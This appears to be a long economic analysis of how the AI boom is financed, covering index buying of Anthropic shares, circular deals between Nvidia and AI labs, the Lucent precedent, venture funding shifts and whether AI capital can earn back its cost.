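Index fund purchases, which Parekh likens to force-feeding, have only a small and indirect effect on Anthropic's survival. The funds buy from other shareholders, so none of the money goes to the company. The expected purchases equal about 7% to 15% of what the listing raised. They may lift the share price for a while, which would let Anthropic sell new shares at a higher price.

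Index buying could matter more if it spread to many companies at once, since index funds buy shares by rule rather than by judging the business. In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that the valuations of AI companies depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reported the central bank's concern that a wave of large listings could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance. But a listing also imposes some discipline. Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts, and investors can see its share price fall on any trading day, whereas a venture fund can leave a stake at last year's value.

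### Divisions inside large companies

Hyperscalers can fund their AI divisions with profits from their other businesses for as long as their managers choose. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while Amazon and Microsoft have large businesses in cloud services, retail or software. The AI divisions don't sell their own shares, so outside shareholders can judge only the company as a whole. Wang and Chen note that companies often report AI revenue together with cloud or software revenue, which makes it hard to tell whether AI pays for itself.

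Suppose a company's older businesses bring in $100 billion of cash a year, and it spends $40 billion on buildings and equipment. The remaining $60 billion can cover an AI division that loses $20 billion a year. If spending on buildings and equipment rises to $110 billion, the company is $10 billion short before it covers the division's losses, so it needs $30 billion from outside. It can no longer fund the division without outside money, even though its older businesses are as profitable as before.

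Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, reported that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest American technology companies spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time. They also raised more than $100 billion in new debt. Cash has become tighter since then, and Amazon's free cash flow is now negative.

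Borrowing gives outsiders only a limited say in a project because lenders rely on the parent company for repayment, as they do at Meta's Hyperion campus. But funding a losing project now means paying interest and getting the consent of lenders or shareholders. Unlike a bank that keeps a failing borrower alive, the parent's managers don't need to hide the losses, because they can describe them as investment, often correctly.

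### The fear of stopping first

Managers also watch their rivals. In a 2025 column carried by The Sun (Malaysia), the financial journalist Edward Chancellor argued that cloud companies face a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The table uses invented figures to show one company's yearly profit in billions of dollars. Its rival faces the same choice.

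| | Rival keeps spending | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps spending | 4 | 14 |
| Company stops | −2 | 10 |

Each company earns more by spending, whatever its rival does, so both spend and make $4 billion each. If both stopped, they would make $10 billion each. Chancellor compares this to European phone companies overpaying for mobile licences in the late 1990s boom. He quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that underinvesting was a much greater risk for Google than overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said something similar, while accepting that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars.

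In this example, if only one company stopped spending, it would be $6 billion a year worse off. The spending is therefore worthwhile for each company, and neither is shielding a weak project. The industry as a whole may still waste capital by building more than its customers need. Customers gain from the resulting lower prices, so the fall in profits overstates the waste.

The dilemma also depends on the spending mostly taking customers from rivals. If demand exceeds supply, as Microsoft said it did in the third quarter, new data centres serve customers nobody else could have served, and the companies are simply expanding. A large amount of idle capacity would support Chancellor's view but hasn't appeared yet. Even so, companies could keep building for some time after demand weakens, for fear that the first to stop might lose customers while the others kept theirs.

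### Which valuations depend on distant profits

Wang and Chen define a bubble as the part of a price that a company's expected future cash doesn't explain. They think it makes sense to ask whether there is a bubble only for separate layers of the AI industry, and they see the greatest risk in privately held AI labs, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres. They propose tests for each layer but do not run them, so their ranking is a judgement based on revenue, costs and history.

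Companies that depend more on distant profits lose more value when investors lower their estimates of those profits. Suppose one company earns $10 billion a year for ever, and investors want a 10% return, so it is worth $100 billion. About $38 billion of that comes from the first five years. A second company is also worth $100 billion but will lose $5 billion in each of those five years, so its later profits must be worth about $119 billion today. If investors cut their estimate of all profits after the fifth year by 30%, the first company's value falls to about $81 billion and the second's to about $64 billion.

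The table sorts the layers by how much their valuations depend on that later period, based on Wang and Chen's account and the 2026 results.

| Layer | Support today | What has to go right later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large profits | Customers keep buying at the current pace |
| Cloud companies | Large profits, mostly from older businesses | New capacity earns more than it costs |
| Data centres | Rent from signed contracts | Tenants renew, or others replace them |
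| AI labs | Fast-growing revenue; heavy losses at OpenAI | Revenue grows several-fold and profit margins hold |
| Applications | Thin profits or none at many companies | Customers stay when a rival offers a similar product |

Chipmakers' profits are real, but accounting makes the industry as a whole look healthier than it is during a boom, a point for which Chancellor cites the strategist Gerard Minack. Suppose a chipmaker sells chips for $6 billion that cost $2 billion to make. It immediately reports a $4 billion profit, while the buyer spreads the $6 billion cost over six years. Their combined profit rises by $3 billion in the first year, before the chips have earned anything from AI customers. If orders then stop, the chipmaker's profit disappears, but the buyer still records $1 billion of cost each year for the rest of the six years.

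The tests are hard to apply to the AI labs. One compares the share price with an estimate of the company's value based on its future cash. In the OpenAI example, the price is no higher than the estimate if revenue reaches $400 billion in 2031, but twice the estimate if revenue reaches only $200 billion. Another test looks for explosive prices, which rise faster the higher they already are, but OpenAI has no daily share price to test, and Anthropic has had one for only about two weeks.

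Even if the price test clearly detected an explosive rise in a company's share price, the cause could be either a bubble or explosive revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third, when it reached about $17 billion.

Applications vary the most. Some would be hard for customers to replace, while others add little to a lab's model and could lose their customers to the next similar product. Shareholders are most likely to be keeping weak projects going in the second group, because these startups have little to sell if they close and their funders have the most to gain, on paper, from another bridge round.

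## How chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs finance one another

Some of the biggest investors in AI labs also sell them chips and computing power. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker has its $10 billion back, has shipped the chips and owns part of the lab. It reports $10 billion of revenue, because American accounting rules let a supplier count the full sale as long as it paid a fair price for the shares. In the revenue figures, this sale looks the same as one to a customer who paid with its own money.

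Real loops involve more companies. Lee (2026) traced one in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, written for the Korean site Prism Agenda. The Japanese investment group SoftBank sold bonds to raise the last $10 billion of its promised investment in OpenAI, and sent the money on 1 October 2026. OpenAI buys chips from Nvidia and rents data centres, including one that an energy company in SoftBank's group is building in Ohio. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has guaranteed the Ohio rent. OpenAI also has money from its customers, so nobody can follow a particular dollar around this loop.

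### Money paid and money promised

The table lists the main deals between suppliers and AI companies, with the terms that the companies announced or the press reported at the time.

| Deal | Supplier provides | Customer buys | Paid or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion for shares; a guarantee of up to $105 billion | Nvidia chips | No payments under the guarantee by 25 October |
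| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Up to 160 million AMD shares, almost free | Up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs chips and AMD's share price rises |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | About $13 billion since 2019, for a stake of about 27% at the time | $250 billion of cloud services | Microsoft has paid most of its part; OpenAI's purchases are mostly still to come |
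| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | Up to $50 billion for shares | $100 billion of extra cloud services over eight years | $15 billion first; the rest depends on conditions |
| Oracle and OpenAI, 2025 | Data centres, which Oracle builds partly with debt | About $300 billion of computing power over five years | Mostly promised |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion for shares | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud services | An upper limit, with payment in stages |
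| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion, on top of an earlier $8 billion | More than $100 billion of cloud services over ten years | $5 billion at signing; the rest depends on milestones |
| Google and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $40 billion for shares | Google's chips and cloud services | $10 billion first; the rest depends on targets |
| Nvidia and xAI, October 2025 | Up to $2 billion for shares | Nvidia chips, through a vehicle that leases them to xAI | An upper limit |
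| Nvidia and CoreWeave | $2 billion for shares in January 2026; a promise to buy unsold capacity | Nvidia chips | Shares paid for; the promise applies only if capacity goes unsold |

In each of the four deals with dollar figures on both sides, the customer agreed to buy at least twice as much as the supplier agreed to invest. The supplier's initial payment can be far smaller still. Amazon first paid OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $20 billion, while the two labs agreed to buy more than $200 billion of cloud services. Oracle has no stake in OpenAI, but it belongs in the chain because it buys chips from Nvidia to serve OpenAI. AMD pays OpenAI with its own shares, which amounts to a discount on the chips.

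Headlines have often overstated these deals. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, was calling the figure "never a commitment" (The News International, *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, 2026). In July, the press reported that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. The contract Nvidia signed in August capped the guarantee at $105 billion. Francis (2026), in *Is there an AI bubble?*, keeps a running map of circular deals among more than thirty companies. Nvidia is a party to almost a third of the deals, and many of the large figures on the map come from letters of intent.

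Nvidia also spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as in the same period a year earlier, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*. It has promised a further $32 billion to neoclouds and guaranteed up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations.

### When a supplier funds what an outsider would refuse

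Suppose a chip sells for 10 and costs 3 to make. A customer has no money, so an investor gives it 10 to buy the chip and receives a stake worth whatever the chip will earn. An outside investor gains only if the stake is worth more than 10. If the investor is the chip's supplier, it gets the 10 back as payment for the chip, so it has spent only 3 and gains if the stake is worth more than that.

That assumes the chip would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid 10 for it, the supplier gives up a profit of 7 by sending it to the customer it funds. The table shows how much each investor gains or loses by investing, compared with not investing.

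| True value of the stake | Outside investor | Supplier with spare chips | Supplier with another buyer waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +2 | +9 | +2 |
| 6 | −4 | +3 | −4 |
| 2 | −8 | −1 | −8 |

When chips are scarce, the supplier's results match the outsider's, so it has no special reason to fund a poor project. If another buyer is possible but not certain, the stake has to be worth more than 3 + 7p, where p is the chance of finding one. If that chance is even, the stake has to be worth more than 6.5.

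Nvidia's actual gross margin is slightly higher than in the example. It was 74.8% in the third quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), so $10 of sales cost Nvidia about $2.50.

A stake worth 6 keeps a weak project going, because at the market price the project costs 10 to finish and earns only 6. But if the chip would otherwise have sat in a warehouse, using it costs the economy only 3, less than the 6 the project earns. In that case the supplier has in effect cut its price for a customer who couldn't pay in full, as airlines do when they sell their last seats cheaply.

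A supplier wastes resources when it funds projects worth less than 3, and accounting can tempt it to do so. If its stake is worth 2, the supplier has lost 1, but its accounts show a profit of 7 on the chip and carry the stake at 10 until somebody marks it down by 8. A manager who cares about this year's share price may like that deal, for much the same reason that a weak Japanese bank liked lending a customer the money to pay the interest it owed the bank.

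The sale can also mislead other people. Customers appear willing to pay 10 for a chip, so the supplier orders more of them, and lenders see a signed contract. CFA Institute's *The Two AI Stories* (2025) describes how long-term contracts between suppliers and the customers they fund encourage banks and private lenders to lend as well.

### Scarce chips and scarce buildings

Chips were scarce in 2025, and Nvidia announced in November that its chips for cloud companies had sold out. Its outstanding orders came largely from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which could pay without Nvidia's help. Nvidia's investments in AI labs that year therefore mostly changed who got the chips. The investments could still misallocate chips if the labs used them less well than the next buyers would have, but Nvidia had little to gain from funding customers it thought were bad.

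Most signs suggest that AI chips were scarce in late 2026. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that the company's suppliers were "working feverishly to build more". Cloud companies' backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts rose from about $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in roughly three months, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). The rents that CoreWeave reports for its older chips also suggest scarcity.

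But chips can't run without buildings and electricity. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in because he was short of powered buildings. If a shortage of buildings is limiting chip sales, a supplier that pays for a new one does sell more chips, and the advantage in the table applies again. That may be one reason Nvidia now guarantees payments for land, power and buildings as well as buying shares.

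Chips could also quickly stop being scarce. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The products it sold in the third quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of sales at that rate. Nvidia expects its sales to grow rapidly. If they don't, it will still have to pay for many of the parts, and most of the 3 in the example will already be spent. It would then gain by funding almost any customer, as long as its stake in that customer was worth something.

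### Guarantees and the promise to CoreWeave

A guarantee can shield a project without any cash changing hands. Suppose a developer can't borrow to build a data centre because lenders doubt that its tenant, an AI lab, will keep paying rent. A chipmaker promises to cover up to 5 of the rent. There is a 30% chance that the lab fails and the chipmaker pays the full 5, so the promise costs it 1.5 on average, and an insurer would charge at least that much. The chipmaker would give the guarantee for nothing, even if it were certain to pay the 5, because the building lets it sell a chip at a profit of 7. If it could sell the chip to another buyer with somewhere to install it, it would want the same fee as the insurer.

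Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio covers a site with 4.25 gigawatts of computing load, for which Nvidia is the exclusive chip supplier. Based on the costs of Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, the site would need about $119 billion of computing equipment. If Nvidia supplied all of it at its current margin, it would make a gross profit of about $89 billion. If it could not have sold those chips elsewhere, it could pay out most of the $105 billion guarantee and still come out ahead.

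Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Its exposure will grow gradually as the projects are built, and the $118 billion is the maximum it could reach.

A guarantee also makes outside investment weak evidence that a project is sound, because the investors rely on the guarantor, as Hyperion's lenders rely on Meta. Drehmann and Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, find that off-balance-sheet commitments from a few large firms raise the credit rating of AI debt and attract institutional investors.

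Nvidia has also promised CoreWeave that until 2032 it will buy the computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others, Schmedders notes. When CoreWeave disclosed the order in September 2025, it put the initial value at $6.3 billion. That is about 13% of CoreWeave's current debt, so the promise protects lenders only in part.

In a glut, the promise could keep open a data centre that ought to close. Say the centre costs 2 a month to run and its computing power is worth only 1 to anyone. If Nvidia has to pay 3 for it, CoreWeave earns 1 a month by staying open, and Nvidia loses 2. Both would be better off if Nvidia paid CoreWeave 1.5 a month to switch the centre off. Nvidia might refuse, however, because every buyer would see from the idle data centres that there were too many of its chips.

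Guarantees and stakes in customers also lose money when a supplier's own sales are falling. If AI demand falls, Nvidia sells fewer chips, its shares in customers lose value, and its guarantees come due. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, calls the company "double exposed". The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calls this problem "wrong-way risk".

### What happened to Lucent's customers

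Telephone equipment makers tried something similar in the late 1990s. Lucent, Nortel, Alcatel and Cisco lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which spent it on the makers' switches, routers and optical equipment. CFA Institute recounts that sales looked strong until traffic and prices fell short of what the borrowers had expected. Many borrowers defaulted, and the equipment makers wrote off loans and unsold inventory.

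Lucent had promised its customers up to about $8.1 billion of credit by the autumn of 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, Winstar, a New York company that sold wireless broadband to office buildings. In late March 2001 Lucent refused to advance about $90 million more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April.

Winstar's creditors sued Lucent, and in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Lucent had to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid it shortly before the bankruptcy. The courts found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report more sales. This is the closest documented match to the stake worth less than 3, because Lucent cared more about reported revenue than about getting its money back. Lucent's own revenue fell from about $29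 billion in its 2000 financial year to $12 billion in 2002, mostly because the whole industry stopped buying.

Relative to sales, Nvidia's promises are similar in scale to Lucent's. The $118 billion of guarantees and the $32 billion for neoclouds together equal about a third of Nvidia's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nvidia can afford them far more easily than Lucent could, because its gross profit that quarter was about $87 billion. However, that profit would be shrinking by the time the guarantees fell due.

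OpenAI is also a stronger customer than Winstar, although it still depends on new money. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate of losses, $30 billion would last about eight months without spending cuts. OpenAI could spend less on new models, so it would probably shrink before it closed.

### How much of the demand is circular

Suppliers have a reasonable defence of these deals. They know the technology better than a bank does, and a supplier that owns shares in a customer has a reason to choose carefully, because it loses money if the customer fails. Kress says Nvidia looks closely at a customer's strength and plans before it helps to finance a data centre. But Japan's main banks also knew their customers well, and they were the most willing to lend to weak ones. Owning shares in a customer also gives a supplier a reason to keep it going once it is failing.

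Outside demand is a better defence, since Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion in the third quarter, mostly from people and businesses with no stake in the chipmakers. Public investors also valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, a year after Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest at about $350 billion. Suppliers therefore didn't need a hidden profit on chips to find the investment attractive. Their other investments look less certain, and Nvidia recorded a $1 billion loss on its unlisted shares in the third quarter.

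Companies don't report how much of their revenue comes from customers they fund, which is why the ECB warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. The available estimates measure different things:

- **Investment in AI companies.** The BIS studied 1,246 AI companies and found that 55.2% of the investment they received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies, as Lee reports. By value, 46.4% of that investment went between companies that also had a supply relationship. Multiplying the two gives about a quarter of all investment. This figure is about investment, and people often quote it as if it were a share of sales.
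- **Nvidia's sales.** Nvidia's revenue was $212 billion in the last two quarters alone, so the $58.1 billion it spent on shares over nine months was less than 28% of its revenue for the period. The true circular share is lower, because it also bought shares in companies that aren't customers. Kress expects the major AI labs to account for about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026.
- **OpenAI's spending.** OpenAI's revenue covered about 48% of its adjusted operating costs in the third quarter, so at most around half of what it spends could be money from suppliers and other investors.
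- **Promised purchases.** The IMF examined 14 deals made since 2023, according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. Investors led by hyperscalers put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt, and secured $1.4 trillion of future revenue. The equity would pay for about a fifth of those purchases. Even with all the debt, about a third would have to come from customers or later investors.

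Outside money therefore seems to have paid for most of suppliers' sales so far. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026 even though its $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI came to nothing, which also suggests that its sales didn't depend on that pledge.

The promised sales are more doubtful because a few labs account for so much of them. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power, and Francis notes that about half falls due before the end of 2030. That is roughly $105 billion a year, one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Its revenue grew by almost half in that quarter, so it may well reach that level. If it doesn't, Amazon and Google will have to decide whether to hold a company they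 partly own to its contracts or ease the terms.

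## Whether AI spending draws capital from better uses

Even if nobody protects weak projects, the AI boom could waste capital by drawing too much of it into AI. Economists test for this by comparing marginal returns, meaning what the last dollar invested in each place earns. If the last dollar earns 5% in one firm and 10% in another, moving it from the first to the second raises total output. Capital is well allocated when no such move would raise output further.

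Suppose firms A and B each produce output equal to the square root of their capital, and 200 units of capital are available. With 100 each, they produce 10 + 10 = 20. If A gets 150 and B gets 50, they produce 12.2 + 7.1 = 19.3, a loss of 3.4%. The last unit of capital adds 0.041 at A and 0.071 at B, so moving some capital from A to B would raise total output.

Now suppose A is 1.5 times as productive, so it produces 1.5 times the square root of its capital. The best split, about 138 for A and 62 for B, produces 25.5. The 150/50 split produces 25.4, within about 0.2% of the best, while an equal split produces 25.

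In this example, output is 1.9% below the best possible whether investors are too optimistic or too pessimistic about firm A. The loss is the same if they wrongly believe that A is 1.5 times as productive as the other firm and choose the 138/62 split, or if A really is 1.5 times as productive and they treat the firms as equal. A lopsided flow of money into AI may therefore be wasteful or not, depending on what AI capital will earn.

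Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow applied this idea in a 2009 study of factories in China, India and the United States. They compared how much revenue factories in the same industry earned from their capital and labour, and took wide gaps as a sign of misallocation. They estimated that narrowing the gaps to the American level would raise total factor productivity in manufacturing by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. The method suits AI poorly because it compares this year's revenue with this year's capital. A company that builds data centres ahead of demand appears to have too much capital, whether or not customers arrive later.

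### Venture capital outside AI

Venture funds choose directly between AI startups and others, so other startups are an obvious place to look for harm. AI companies received 65.4% of investment in American startups in 2025, according to NVCA (2026), the venture capital trade association. Its quarterly count with the data firm PitchBook put the share at 86% for the first half of 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026), and *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) put it at 82.7% for the first nine months. Worldwide, the share was almost two-thirds in the third quarter, according to *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026).

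But AI's share of startup funding can rise without other startups raising less. The table shows PitchBook-NVCA's US figures in billions of dollars. Funding for other startups is the total minus AI funding.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI startups | 121 | 84 | 71 | 116 | 209 | 356 |
| Other startups | 237 | 153 | 96 | 99 | 110 | 57 |
| AI's share | 34% | 36% | 42% | 54% | 65% | 86% |

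Funding for other startups fell by 60% between 2021 and 2023, but funding for AI startups was falling too, so the end of cheap money explains the drop better than AI does. Funding for other startups has risen slightly each year since 2023, and it kept up that pace in the first half of 2026. The AI total is so large because of a handful of deals. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies took $195.6 billion (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). Some of the money in these deals came from companies such as Amazon and Nvidia, which probably wouldn't have spent it on medical startups instead.

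AI may still have kept funding for other startups from recovering. That funding remains at about half its 2021 level, and investors pay much more for AI companies. In the first half of 2026, the median AI startup raising its Series A, usually the first large round, was valued at $83 million before the new money, against $44 million for the median startup outside AI. To raise $15 million, the AI startup would give investors a stake of about 15%, and the other startup about 25%.

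Rick Zullo, who runs the venture firm Equal Ventures, told PitchBook-NVCA that strong companies outside the fashionable fields "end up looking like zombies in venture portfolios." He meant growing companies that already bring in cash. Unlike zombie firms in the economic sense, they can cover their costs but struggle to attract investors. Startups that last raised money in 2021 have also lost value. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reported that their shares were selling at a 59.1% discount.

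New companies, at least, can still get started. About 5,700 startups raised their first venture money in the first half of 2026, which would set a record if the pace held. Rounds below $100 million brought in $51.4 billion, about the same pace as in 2025.

### Investment in the rest of the economy

Outside venture capital, the sums are larger and the causes are harder to separate. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found that capital spending by Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. It is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026, equal to almost 14% of private fixed investment in the United States, although the companies spend part of it abroad. Wachter and Wachter also cite an estimate that American companies' equipment investment would have shrunk without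 AI.

In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American think tank, blames this weakness on uncertainty over tariffs, mass deportations, doubts about the independence of the Federal Reserve, and a tax law that pushed interest rates up. All of these would have discouraged investment even without an AI boom. EPI also found that companies were paying for most AI investment out of their profits, so in 2025 they were not competing much for loans.

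That defence is weaker in 2026, because AI companies now borrow far more. But other factors are also keeping interest rates up. In the PitchBook-NVCA report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan blamed rising inflation mainly on the conflict in the Middle East, which had raised the cost of oil, gas and fertiliser.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025) that hopes for AI have raised the return investors demand from every other industry, which leaves manufacturing short of money. In Wachter and Wachter's model, which gives a possible size for this effect, the AI boom raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point and the extra return that shareholders want by about three points. A manufacturer funded entirely by shareholders who used to want 8% would then need about 11.5%, and would drop a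 factory expected to return 10%.

However, the rise in required returns comes from a model, and stock prices provide little evidence for it. When share prices are high relative to profits, companies can usually raise money cheaply. EPI found that the ratio of share prices to profits was the highest on record outside the dotcom boom. Prices could be that high while investors demanded much higher returns only if they also expected profits to rise sharply.

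The evidence of competition is clearer for physical inputs. According to a trade association cited by Hong (2026) in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, data centres made up nearly 46% of private office construction in the United States in 2025, compared with less than 5% a decade earlier. In December 2025, the memory-chip maker Micron announced that it would stop selling its own brand of memory to consumers so that it could supply AI customers. Meta has offered some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

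Electricity shows the problem best. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, uses auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the 2025–26 cost to existing and planned data centres.

Bidding up a price does not by itself misallocate resources. If a data centre earns more from a megawatt than an aluminium smelter does, it is efficient for the data centre to outbid the smelter. The outcome is inefficient if the data centre has more funding than its prospects justify, or if other people pay part of its costs. The PJM figures give reason for concern about the second problem, because households share the cost of the auctions.

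### What AI capital would have to earn

Wachter and Wachter worked backwards from the spending to the productivity gain that would make it worthwhile. They start with a stock of $620 billion of AI capital, the amount that $155 billion a year would maintain if a quarter of it wore out annually. In their model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by g, firms spend over four years:

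155 + 620 × (g − 1) + 3 × 155 × g (in billions of dollars)

The terms cover the first year's replacements, the expansion, and three years of replacements for the larger stock. The five companies are on course to spend $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027, so g is about 2.7. If no further jumps follow, the gain adds about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. If two more jumps of the same size follow, it adds 58 points. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to total factor productivity over ten years.

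This calculation cannot show that the spending is wise, because it assumes that firms aren't destroying value. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that each may be building for customers only one of them can win. When they ran the calculation for each company separately, Amazon's plans made sense if its AI productivity doubled, while Oracle's required a sixfold rise. Oracle also has the weakest credit rating of the five.

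Their assumptions give a useful target for earnings. If investors want a 15% annual return and the equipment loses 25% of its value each year, each dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year after running costs. The capital stock should be about $1.67 trillion by 2027, so it would have to earn about $670 billion a year. Storm quotes a similar J.P. Morgan estimate, calculated on a different basis, that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year for a 10% return on its investments through 2030.

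OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Cloud companies also earn AI revenue by renting computing power to many businesses and using AI to sell advertising. But the labs' payments to cloud companies come out of the same $108 billion, so adding cloud revenue to the labs' revenue would count some money twice. If the labs' revenue doubled every year, it would pass $650 billion in a little over two and a half years. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than that, while OpenAI's has reportedly been flat for two months.

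The most pessimistic prominent forecast comes from Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, which estimated in October that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue to reach them, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. It also warned that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets by the end of 2030. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, noted that the consultancy Bain had recently reached a similar result.

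Much of Gartner's gap comes from its deadline. Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, so a target of $8.5 trillion seems to require owners to recover the whole cost by the end of 2030, even for chips they buy that year. The table shows, in trillions of dollars, how the gap changes if they recover each year's spending in equal parts over the following three or five years. It assumes spending of $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026, and $1.2, $1.4, $1.6 and $1.8 trillion in the next four years, which fits Gartner's totals.

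| Time to recover the cost | Cost to recover by 2030 | Financing and return | Total needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by 2030 (Gartner) | 7.5 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Three years | 4.2 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Five years | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

Electricity and staff costs would widen even the smaller gaps, which also depend heavily on how AI companies divide their revenue. Hong reports that Gartner assigns at most 30% of AI revenue to infrastructure, so $3.6 trillion for infrastructure implies about $12 trillion in total AI revenue. If data-centre owners received 40%, they would get $4.8 trillion, enough to cover the total in the five-year case. A 40% share is likely if computing power stays scarce and unlikely if there is a glut.

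A month after its warning, Gartner forecast that spending on AI infrastructure would rise 53% in 2027, to $2.4 trillion. It said customers' use of AI models was growing faster than it had expected. Greater use is good for revenue, but the higher spending would also raise the amount that owners have to earn back.

### From more code to more software

Customers will keep paying only if AI produces something they value. Programming is the best test so far because companies adopted AI for it early and widely. A 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and reviewers did not later reverse a larger share of them.

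Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users, and AI sped up these steps much less.

A 30% gain can still be worth a lot. If a programmer used to produce ten releases a year, each worth $20,000 to the employer, three more would be worth $60,000, enough to justify an expensive AI subscription. But if the extra releases mostly win users from other software, the employer's gain is partly a competitor's loss, and the economy gains less than $60,000. The result on downloads suggests that this is happening to some extent.

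### Storm's case for waste

In September 2025, Storm argued in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* that generative AI had peaked and that more chips and data would not improve it much. He cited the disappointing launch of GPT-5 and an experiment by Apple researchers in which leading models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

Results from 2026 have made this claim outdated. When Epoch AI launched its hardest set of mathematics problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in a revised version. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

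Storm's December 2025 argument about costs and revenue doesn't depend on AI having peaked, because a better model can still lose money. He relied on an estimate that Ed Zitron, a writer on the AI industry, had worked out with the Financial Times. It estimated that OpenAI spent more than $12.4 billion on running its models over seven quarters and took in at least $6.8 billion in revenue. Storm expected OpenAI's costs to keep rising faster because newer models do far more computing for each answer.

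Some of Storm's figures don't support his conclusion. He wrote that the price of processing a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, fell from $20 to $0.40, while a typical business query grew from fewer than 220 tokens to about 22,000. At those prices, the cost of a query at least doubled, from at most 0.44 cents to about 0.88 cents, but the newer query also does much more work. Storm also says that the cost of running AI applications rose about tenfold in two years, but heavier use could explain much of that, and customers pay for some of it.

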